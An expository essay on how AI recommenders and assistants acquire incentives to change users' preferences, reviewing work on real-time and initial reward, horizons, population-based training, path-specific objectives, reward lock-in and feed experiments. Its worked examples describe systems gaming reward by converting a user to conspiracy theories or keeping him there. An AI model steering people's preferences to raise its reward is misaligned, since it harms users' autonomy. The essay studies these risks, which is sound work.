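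The definition also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. The best policy for this objective ignores the person, but its random actions may still change her, which counts as an incentive for influence under the definition. They chose this broad definition because accidental changes can also do harm.

Inaction is hard to define. A chatbot can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in one of their examples, because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If inaction meant a blank page, ordinary news might count as influence. An assistant that Alice has relied on for a year can't do nothing either, because its silence would affect her.

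Whether a system counts as influencing people can depend on the baseline chosen. Suppose a company compares its new assistant with last year's version, under which 60 in 100 people also gave up their diet. It will find no influence, at least on this measure, although both versions doubled the number. Carroll and colleagues still think the inaction policy is useful for theoretical analysis, and advise more caution about influence where that policy is especially hard to define. That seems right, but it also means that an auditor could not apply the definition to a real product without first deciding what to compare the product with.

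### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with Bob, who initially has no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can expose him to them or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he reverts whenever the system does nothing. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but the converted Bob would want it always to do so.

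The first exposure scores −100, because the original Bob judges it. Each later exposure scores +100, because the converted Bob does.

| Number of exposures | Score of the latest one | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | +100 | +100 |
| 10 | +100 | +800 |

For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises real-time reward exposes Bob every time. It never has to deceive him, and once converted, Bob sincerely approves.

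One could defend the result by arguing that if Bob really does gain 100 points a step for the rest of his life, those gains may outweigh a bad first day. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence assumes both that we can add up a person's rewards over time and that scores from different versions of him share a common scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

The original Bob could perhaps protect himself by scoring the first exposure below −900, the score needed to bring the total for ten exposures below zero. But if he may adjust his scores to change the outcome, so may the converted Bob, and the two could go on countering each other forever.

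In another of their examples, real-time reward favours influence that *neither* version of the person wants:

| The person's cognitive state | System does nothing | System influences her |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

In both states she scores doing nothing 5 points higher than influencing her. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15. Influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because she scores everything 20 points higher in the influenced state. The influence may have some merit if the higher scores mean that she is happier, but it has none if she has only become a more generous rater, and the scores are the same in both cases. Her case is a stronger objection to real-time reward than Bob's because it doesn't depend on favoring the original person's preferences over the influenced person's.

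The mathematics also does not show that such influence is always bad. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Bob's, but with influence that many people would welcome. An AI personal trainer can nudge a tired person until she is energised and wants the nudging.

### What happens over long horizons

Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 covers a finite world that meets these conditions:

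- The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the original one, $\theta_0$.
- Each action has a certain result, with no element of chance.
- She moves to the influenced state, $\theta_\Delta$, only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a particular state of the world, which it is able to reach.
- Once she is in $\theta_\Delta$, she cannot go back.

Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited number of steps, when the system follows $\pi$ from state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never influence her, and $s'_\Delta$ the state of the world just after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\epsilon$,

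$$\bar{r}(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \epsilon$$

Real-time reward can create an incentive to influence the person. If she would give higher scores in the long run after being influenced than she ever would without that influence, then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon includes influencing her.

In the proof, the system needs a fixed number of steps to reach the right state and influence Alice, so it can lose only a fixed amount of reward in doing so. Afterwards it gains more than $\epsilon$ per step on average, and over enough steps this exceeds any fixed loss. For example, if influencing Alice loses 50 points on the first step and gains 1 point on each later step, the total gain exceeds the loss from the 52nd step onward.

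The theorem uses an undiscounted sum of rewards, and discounting can change whether influence is worthwhile. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, all the later gains in Alice's case are worth at most 9 points, and influencing her is never worthwhile. With a factor of 0.99, those gains are worth up to 99 points, which is enough to make influencing her worthwhile.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob's example because he can change back, although similar arithmetic applies. It also doesn't show how long the horizon must be in any real case, or that a training method would find the influencing policy. Its main condition, that some reachable version of the person gives higher scores, is fairly weak, since some change in a user's tastes could probably make her easier to please.

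### Why a short horizon is no cure

Training systems to look only one step ahead can fail, as Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows. A misleading headline gets more reward now than ordinary news, but it disillusions the user with the recommendations, and she then gives lower scores. A system that considers only the present step always shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it. One that plans further ahead at every step shows news, because it takes into account the lower scores she would give after losing trust. If the interaction has a fixed last step, the best policy shows news until then and clickbait at the end, because there are no later scores to lower.

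Carroll and colleagues find that a longer horizon matters in three ways. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system cannot learn a ten-step strategy from five-step training. It gives the system more time to recover the reward it initially loses by influencing someone, as with Bob. It can also make the system account for later losses, as with clickbait. An example in their appendix combines all three. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step, while influencing her earns −10, −10, 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. This could describe a game that annoys people for two sessions, hooks them, and then slowly bores them.

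| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Too short to change her |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Influence is possible but does not pay |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Influence still does not pay |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence still pays |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Influence no longer pays |

A developer who knew these numbers could avoid the incentive to influence users by choosing a horizon of 5 or 16, but nobody knows them for real users. In a contrived example, the incentive exists at every odd horizon and at no even one, although Carroll and colleagues think such switching is very unlikely in practice.

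The time horizon a system optimizes over also affects which kinds of influence increase its reward. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that a horizon long enough that clickbait no longer increases reward may also be long enough for a system to learn to encourage addiction. They consider it an open question whether commercial recommenders learn such strategies.

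It can even be hard to tell what horizon a system has. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately but was meant to maximise watch time over the whole session. Its horizon was nominally one step, yet its reward depended on the videos that came afterwards.

### Incentives that the training set-up reveals

Developers can also reveal an incentive by accident, without changing the reward or the horizon. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where a learner changes the data it will later receive. This shift can be good, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. It is a problem when a news recommender raises its accuracy by making readers' interests more predictable, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

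The researchers built two tests, simple enough that a learner would almost certainly act on the incentive once the training set-up revealed it. In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step, and so easier to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now. A learner passes if it does not give up accuracy now to make its future task easier.

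The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately than cooperating, but it lowers the next reward by a whole point. A learner trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect. Cooperation is the warning sign here, because it means the learner is giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation.

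Learners with ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, and each learner still trained only on the present step, but learners in large populations often failed the tests. Those that happened to cooperate were in a better position at each comparison, so the selection step copied them. Failures were more common when comparisons were more frequent.

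Some learners failed even when the comparison came after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with high reward. A similar correlation can mislead Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even without a population. In three of five runs, Q-learning cooperated about 80–90% of the time, although it was supposed to maximize only immediate reward.

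A company could create the same kind of selection without thinking of it as training. If it trains several recommenders on immediate clicks and each month keeps the one whose users are most active, it favours systems that have changed their users in profitable ways.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. This worked in the two tests, with some exceptions when populations were small, but not in a simulated news recommender. In that simulation, users grow more interested in whatever topic the system puts first, and those who like their recommendations use the service more.

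Population-based training made the simulated recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers had built some drift in interests into the simulation, so it shows that the choice of training method can increase drift but cannot show that real readers behave this way. The extra drift appeared only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, so weak systems may give a false impression of safety.

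### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Tests like these can reveal an incentive after training. Another approach uses causal diagrams to look for it beforehand. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), the diagrams have one kind of node for the system's decisions, another for its reward, and a third for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. The paper examines which nodes the system has an incentive to observe and which it has an incentive to control.

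Their first definition was too broad because it included events that the system could not feasibly bring about, as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a later concept, the instrumental control incentive, which it takes from *Agent Incentives* (2021). A system has this incentive over a variable $X$ if the expected reward changes when the system's best action stays the same but $X$ takes the value it would have had after a different action.

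Bob's case passes this test if we treat three exposures as one decision. Their total reward is +100, but only because they change his cognitive state. If Bob saw the same material but his cognitive state developed as it would have under inaction, he would score each exposure −100, for a total of −300.

The diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and then to the reward. A recommendation affects clicks directly, but it also affects the user's interests, which affect later clicks, so an incentive to control her interests is possible. Whether it exists depends on the probabilities and reward values, which the diagram leaves out.

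The check is reliable only if the diagram is correct. *Agent Incentives* gives two diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy, but only one identifies the incentives correctly. A developer therefore has to know what causes what, because data on which events occur together is not enough to identify the incentives.

### Removing the reward for influence

If the incentive needs a complete chain of arrows, a developer can remove it by cutting the chain. Farquhar and colleagues do this for what they call delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. These are hard to write a reward for, and a system that deliberately changes them can easily do harm. Nobody has to say which beliefs are desirable, because the aim is only to remove the system's incentive to change them.

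Let $Z(a)$ be how the delicate part develops if the system takes action $a$, and let $\bar{a}$ be a default action. The usual objective scores $a$ by the total reward $U(a, Z(a))$. Leaving aside a constant, the path-specific objective scores it by

$$U(a, Z(\bar{a}))$$

The calculation includes the action's other effects but sets the delicate part to what it would have been under the default action. If the default is inaction, three exposures for Bob score −300, so the system leaves him alone.

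In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him to get the 10 points. An agent using the path-specific calculation gives the short way 0 points, as if he were still on the path, so it goes the long way.

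The agent responds to changes that it did not try to cause. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Likewise, if Bob's friends convince him of conspiracy theories, the system may start showing them to him. This flexibility will often be useful, as with Alice's new taste for pasta, but many people would still object in Bob's case.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. In the selection step, they scored recommenders as if users' interests had developed under a default, such as recommendations picked at random. One simpler version kept interests as they were at the start, and the other let each user's interest in her favourite topic grow slightly. All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully lowering accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The random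 default did marginally best.

Users' preferences still drifted considerably, because users in the simulation grow more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. An accurate system keeps showing people their favourite topics, so it changes their preferences faster, even though the selection step no longer rewards it for doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and their method is safe only where that holds. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, because these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also describe a user who would be radicalised by the content he finds most interesting. A system that only tries to interest him would radicalise him as a side effect. It would have no instrumental control incentive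 over his beliefs, but it could still have an incentive for influence under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition. The claim that a system "has no incentive to influence users" therefore depends on the definition of incentive.

The method is also hard to apply outside simulations. Developers need a correct causal diagram and some way to observe the delicate part, which is difficult when it is a belief. They also need to choose a default action, which again requires specifying what it means to do nothing. Then they need to know how people would have developed under that default. For effects that last longer than one step, experiments alone cannot show this, so developers need further assumptions or a simulator.

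Cutting the chain can also remove a reason to treat people well. In the clickbait example, a far-sighted system avoids misleading headlines because they disillusion the user and lower its later reward. If the calculation assumes that she stays as trusting as she would have been without the clickbait, this loss disappears. Carroll and colleagues find that clickbait becomes the best policy again under an objective of this kind. A developer could exclude trust from the delicate part, as Farquhar and colleagues did with users' loyalty to the service, and protect only the user's interests and beliefs. The system would then have a reason to keep her trust, but also an incentive to win it by any means that worked.

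## Holding to the preferences measured at the start

The system had a reason to convert Bob because he gave it high scores once he was a conspiracy theorist. A developer could remove that reason by ignoring those scores, measuring what Bob wants at the start and judging everything the system does afterwards by that measurement. Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

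This objective differs from real-time reward only in the subscript. It uses $\theta_0$, the person's cognitive state at the start, so the same reward function scores every step. If Bob starts with no interest in conspiracy theories, the objective works well. Ten exposures to them score −1,000 instead of +800, so the system doesn't show him any.

Developers hold a system to the preferences measured at the start when they fit a reward model once and then train the system on it. Suppose a developer asks a man what he wants from a personal therapy chatbot, fits a reward model to his answers, and trains the chatbot on long simulated conversations scored by that model. If he endorsed unhealthy habits of thought when he answered, the chatbot will learn to encourage them, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

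Most chatbots resemble this approach less closely. A company usually fits one reward model to the judgements of many annotators on many different days, so the model reflects a blend of people and moods. Annotators also judge an answer after reading it, so they can favour an answer because it persuaded them, which preferences fixed beforehand would prevent. And standard RLHF trains a model on one answer at a time, while the worst effects of initial reward build up over many steps. Carroll and colleagues don't find these differences reassuring, because an accidental blend of preferences is unlikely to weigh those preferences correctly.

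### Reward lock-in

Suppose the developers first measure Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. Under the initial reward, every exposure to conspiracy content scores +100 for as long as the system runs, so the system keeps exposing him to it. If the system did nothing, Bob would return to the preferences he had before he became a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues add a small chance that Bob recovers anyway. Suppose he recovers on one day in twenty, perhaps because he talks to his sister. That day he would score another exposure at −100, but the objective still counts it as +100, so the system shows him more of the material and he is converted again by the next day. Bob is therefore recovered on about 5% of days, when he would otherwise have been recovered all the time. This is reward lock-in, in which the system keeps a person at, or returns them to, the preferences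 its objective was built on.

A system can also lock in someone's initial preferences by keeping her away from an experience that would change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that plays the cooking game *Overcooked* with a woman who at first enjoys only delivering plates of soup. Her liking for handling onions is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and her liking for plates is $1-\theta$. Doing a task makes her enjoy it more, so each onion she puts in a pot moves $\theta$ halfway to 1. A single onion would raise $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5, and she might then prefer to work on the other side of the kitchen, where she would deliver fewer plates. A robot trained on her initial reward therefore has an incentive to block her from reaching the onions, even when adding one would raise the team's score with almost no downside, and she never learns that she would have enjoyed handling them.

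### Derek becomes a poet

Optimizing initial reward can also move people away from the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step of his new life at −10.

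The assistant still optimizes for the ambitions Derek had at the start, so it keeps encouraging him to write. Suppose Derek originally valued each step as a poet at +10. After another hundred steps, the objective has risen by 1,000 points, while his scores at the time add up to −1,000. The assistant would behave the same way if he scored each step at −10,000, because the scores he gives now aren't in the formula. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward. An assistant optimizing real-time reward would have left Derek alone, although that objective did badly with Bob.

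Derek wanted to write even if it made him unhappy. That is a fair reason to help him start, but a much weaker reason to push him to continue for decades after he has tried it and wants to stop.

Derek's change of heart is a side effect of granting his wish, but in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system earns its reward by changing the person. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. To get him to drink two units, his assistant has to make him want three, which it can do by making him anxious about dehydration. The original Charlie scores the result at 0, an improvement on −1, but the anxious Charlie scores it at −5. Carroll and colleagues concede that this example is less plausible than Derek's. It still shows that a system can gain by changing people even if its objective ignores their later preferences,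 because those preferences affect what people do, and the objective scores what they do.

### Measuring again

The obvious reply is to repeat the measurement. If developers refit the reward model every six months, no objective can be more than six months old. Whether this helps depends on why the person changed, as two cases show:

| Stage | Alice takes up running | Bob is already a conspiracy theorist |
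|---|---|---|
| First measurement | She prefers soup | He wants conspiracy theories |
| System's behaviour | It serves soup | It shows him conspiracy theories |
| Effect on the person | None; she comes to prefer pasta because of her running | He stays convinced because of what he sees |
| Second measurement | She prefers pasta | He wants conspiracy theories |
| After retraining | It serves pasta | It shows him conspiracy theories |

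Retraining works for Alice, though if her tastes are equally likely to change at any point in the six months, her system's objective will be out of date for three months on average. Bob's second measurement is just as accurate as hers, but it changes nothing, because the system's own behavior has led him to sincerely endorse what it is doing.

Measuring preferences more often would not help Bob either. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that replans at every step, using the person's current preferences and assuming they will last, which is like retraining continuously. It releases Derek as soon as he dislikes being a poet, but it keeps Bob where he is because his new preferences support what the system is doing. Even Derek may not be safe, because if giving up poetry revived his ambition, the system would send him back to it.

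Retraining can also turn a small side effect into a large one. Suppose a news feed gives a reader as much politics as she says she wants, and each six months of reading raises her interest to 1.1 times the share it showed her. She starts at 20%. If the developers never measure again, the feed stays at 20% politics and her interest settles at 22%. If they retrain the feed to match her new interest after each period, her interest reaches 52% after ten rounds, even though the feed never shows her more politics than she asked for.

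Some retraining also lengthens a system's horizon. A recommender like YouTube's in 2016 picks videos one at a time by predicted session watch time. The company deploys it, records how long the sessions last, refits the predictions and deploys it again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a form of policy iteration, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Refitting the predictions estimates how well the current policy does, and picking the video with the highest prediction improves on it. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, the cycle ends at the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session, including through any influence on the viewer that increases watch time later. Real predictions contain errors, and companies also filter and reorder the results, so the effect is probably weaker in practice, though Carroll and colleagues leave open how much weaker.

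To retrain safely, developers need to know what caused a change in preferences, as *Moral Change or Noise?* also argues. They cannot learn this just by measuring the preferences again. In Bob's case, they could switch the system off for a few days and then ask him again. This works because he reverts when the system does nothing, so it would not work for someone whose change was permanent.

### When everyone uses the same systems

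Retraining on a whole population raises the same difficulty, because the people who supply the new data have been using the old model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish this problem from model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on text that other models wrote. Developers can reduce model collapse by filtering out machine-written text or paying people to write new material. Neither step removes a model's influence on the writers, so their data would not be independent of the model.

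Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, describe a person's values by a point $V$ and her assistant's record of them by a point $M$. A third point, $E$, stands for the values that would suit her present circumstances. Leaving out the influence of friends and random changes, each step follows two rules:

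$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

The person learns from experience at rate $w$, which moves her towards $E$. Her assistant pulls her back towards its record of her at rate $\alpha$, and it updates that record at rate $\lambda$. If her circumstances change at a steady speed $v$, these rules imply that her values eventually trail behind them by

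$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Without an assistant, the gap would be $v/w$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $w = 0.1$, the assistant has the following effect:

| Assistant's update rate $\lambda$ | Gap compared with having no assistant |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as large |
| 0.1 | 3 times as large |
| 0.02 | 11 times as large |
| 0 | Grows without limit |

The last row is for an assistant that never updates its first measurement. Its user's preferences change only a third as fast as her circumstances do. In this model, retraining the assistant faster narrows that gap, but never completely stops the assistant from slowing the change in her preferences.

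Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps". In their model, people use an assistant more when its record of their values is close to the values they hold now, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. A person's values and her assistant's record of them can therefore both lag behind her circumstances while she remains entirely satisfied with the assistant. All of this depends on $\alpha$, which they assume rather than measure. They also assume that some set of values best suits the circumstances, though they say they intend no ethical claim by this.

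### The lock-in hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues give each person her own assistant. When millions of people share one model, their views can also converge. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the feedback loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. The paper supports this hypothesis with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

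In the theorem, $N-1$ people and one language model all estimate the same unknown number. Each person collects her own noisy evidence and also hears the model's estimate, which the model forms from everyone's reported views. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the model gives to each person, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the model, where a weight of 1 means trusting another's view as much as one's own. The group is certain never to settle on the true value if

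$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

This happens because people count evidence twice. A person doesn't realise that the model's estimate already includes her own, so she becomes too confident when she hears it. The model then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone. Each round multiplies the recycled evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. When this factor is 0.9, the recycled evidence fades and new observations correct the group's mistakes. When it is 1.1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a constant rate, so errors from the first few rounds outweigh everything people observe later. All 15 simulated runs at 1.1 ended on a wrong value.

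Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 people both weights need only exceed 0.1, but they acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the model averages people's views instead of adding up their evidence, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$, so people would have to trust the model more than their own evidence, whatever the size of the group. The theorem also concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies to preferences only by analogy.

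In the simulation, GPT-4.1-nano played 100 people with opinions on a contested question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that summarised the group's opinions and reported them back. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group's opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four questions, and in one case two opposed camps became a single extreme one over 200 rounds. The result shows that the loop can work in ordinary language under favourable conditions. The researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived during the discussion, whereas real people also talk to one another and read the news.

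The real conversations come from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured how widely the concepts connected with morality, politics or religion were spread across the tree. Over the year, this diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. By this measure, the trend took a statistically significant downward turn at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one.

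To check whether the same people had changed, the researchers analysed the most active 1% of users separately. All six versions of this test pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the version using their main measure was not ($p = 0.07$). They describe the evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. For instance, a new version may be better at some tasks and attract more requests for them without changing anyone's values. The data also cannot show that a new version had learned narrower views from its users, which would have to happen for this to be lock-in rather than ordinary influence.

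Other research has mostly studied one pass through the loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies in which AI improved each person's stories and ideas but made them more like other people's. They add that nobody has studied what happens when the more uniform work becomes training data. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) proposes estimating part of the risk before release by sampling many ideas from a model and comparing the overlap among them to the overlap among people's own ideas.

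The loss of diversity isn't inevitable. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with a language model that asked them questions ended up with more varied ideas than they started with. A model that made suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in one experiment but not another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks made up only of AI systems lost diversity as they revised one another's stories, while networks that included people kept a better balance. These experiments measured ideas and stories, and people may give up an idea for a story much more readily than a moral conviction. Lock-in of preferences across a population is therefore a plausible risk with a worked-out mechanism, but nobody has yet observed a complete case.

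### Tying oneself to the mast

People sometimes want a system to hold them to their earlier preferences. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, a crew maximizing real-time reward would untie him, while a crew maximizing initial reward would save his life by keeping him tied up.

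Alice does much the same when she asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Carroll and colleagues trace the idea through economics. In 1955, Robert Strotz wrote that people who expect to abandon a plan can either bind themselves to it in advance or make only plans they will actually follow. Thomas Schelling later studied how people enforce rules on themselves, often with someone else's help. An AI assistant could be unusually good at helping because a friend might get tired of refusing and the assistant would not. But Carroll and colleagues note that the assistant's commitment is credible only if the user can't switch it off, which would make it dangerous for other reasons.

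Ulysses chose to be bound, knew which temptation he would face, and expected his crew to untie him once the ship had passed. Bob never asked anyone to keep him a conspiracy theorist. Derek asked for help to become a poet, but he didn't ask his assistant to ignore him if he changed his mind. Initial reward treats all three men alike, because it turns whatever a person wanted when preferences were measured into a permanent instruction. A developer could instead hold the system only to commitments that a person has explicitly made and that have a limited subject and an end date.

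Alice also needs a way to cancel her rule, since she made it when she was ill and later recovered. Her assistant might agree to drop the rule if she asked on three mornings in a row. A craving at midnight would not pass this test, but a considered decision in June to eat for long-distance running would. But she would pass just as easily if the assistant had spent the spring soothing her worries about her health.

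## Evidence that systems in use change what people want

Studying Alice alone can't show developers whether her assistant changed what she wants, because they can't observe what she would have wanted without it. With thousands of users, they could give the assistant to a randomly chosen half and compare what the two groups want.

A good study of whether a system changes what people want has a comparison group, because people's preferences also change without the system. It measures the same people before they start using the system and again weeks later, since a change that disappears by the next morning is probably a mood. It also measures preferences, which are harder to record than clicks or beliefs. A user may click on more politics only because her feed contains more of it, and someone who learns that her soup is salty will order something else even though her tastes haven't changed.

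Researchers could use such studies to support three separate claims. The first is that a system *can* change what people want, which they can test by controlling how a system behaves and observing the effect on its users. The second is that systems do this in ordinary use. The third, and hardest to establish, is that training favoured the behaviour because changing what people want earned reward, as the theory of incentives for influence predicts.

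### Forecasting a change before release

A company could avoid unwanted changes in users' preferences more easily if it could predict them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to predict them in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They describe a user's preferences at step $t$ by a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item by a matching list $x$. The item's value to the user is $u_t^\top x$, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if a user scores politics at 2 and sport at −1, an item that is half politics and half sport is worth 0.5 to her.

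The company never sees a user's preferences $u_t$, only which items it offered her and which one she picked. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these records to estimate a user's current preferences from her history, and they correct the network when its estimate makes her actual next choice unlikely. This requires an assumption about how people choose, and they use a version of Boltzmann rationality. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they simulate a user choosing from the items it offers, add her choice to her history, estimate her preferences again, and repeat.

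Deciding which changes are good would be much harder, so they list a few that they consider fairly harmless and call these *safe shifts*. The crudest is no change at all from the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. Another is the change she would go through with a recommender that picked items at random, which they call a natural preference shift and use as a stand-in for having no recommender. They then measure how far a recommender $\pi$ takes her from a safe shift:

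$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item she picks at step $t$ when using $\pi$. The formula compares the item's value under the preferences she has developed with its value under those she would have had after the safe shift. If a political video is worth 3 to her now but would have been worth −1 after months of a random feed, that step adds 4 to the distance.

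The penalty works by giving the recommender credit for all three versions of the user. It trains to maximise the expected total of

$$x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}$$

where $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ stands for her preferences under the random feed, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the weights. The first term is real-time reward and the second is initial reward, so the objective is a compromise between them with a third standard added. With equal weights, a political video worth 3, −1 and −1 scores 1 in total. A cooking video worth 2 by all three standards scores 6, so the recommender shows that one, although the user would now prefer the politics.

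Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more reward by shifting users towards those preferences. One recommender optimized only one step ahead, and another used reinforcement learning over a long horizon. The table shows the total value of the items users picked, by each standard.

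| Recommender | Preferences users developed | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove most users into one small region of preferences. It earned the most engagement, but the items it led users to pick had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

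A real company can't observe its users' true preferences, so it would have to train its recommender on a model of them. When the researchers did the same, the long-horizon recommender's true total across the three standards was 15.5 with the penalty and 3.4 without it. The learned model's estimate of the second total was 7.2, which was too high for the more harmful system but still ranked the two correctly.

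These totals do not show that users would be better off, because the researchers judge the penalised recommender by the same sum it was trained to maximise. The penalty also discourages good changes that are not on the list. If Alice discovered running through her feed and came to love it, her new enthusiasm would count against the recommender. And because the researchers chose a simulation in which a recommender scores higher by changing people, the results do not show how often real recommenders do so. The researchers acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

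### Experiments on real feeds

The best-known field experiments took place during the 2020 US election on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. According to Bocconi University, a study conducted with Meta found that turning off Facebook's ranking algorithm had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that posts from sources that share a user's politics are common on Facebook but do not polarize the people who see them.

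In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly gave active US users of X, formerly Twitter, either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Their paper reports that users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on several questions. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

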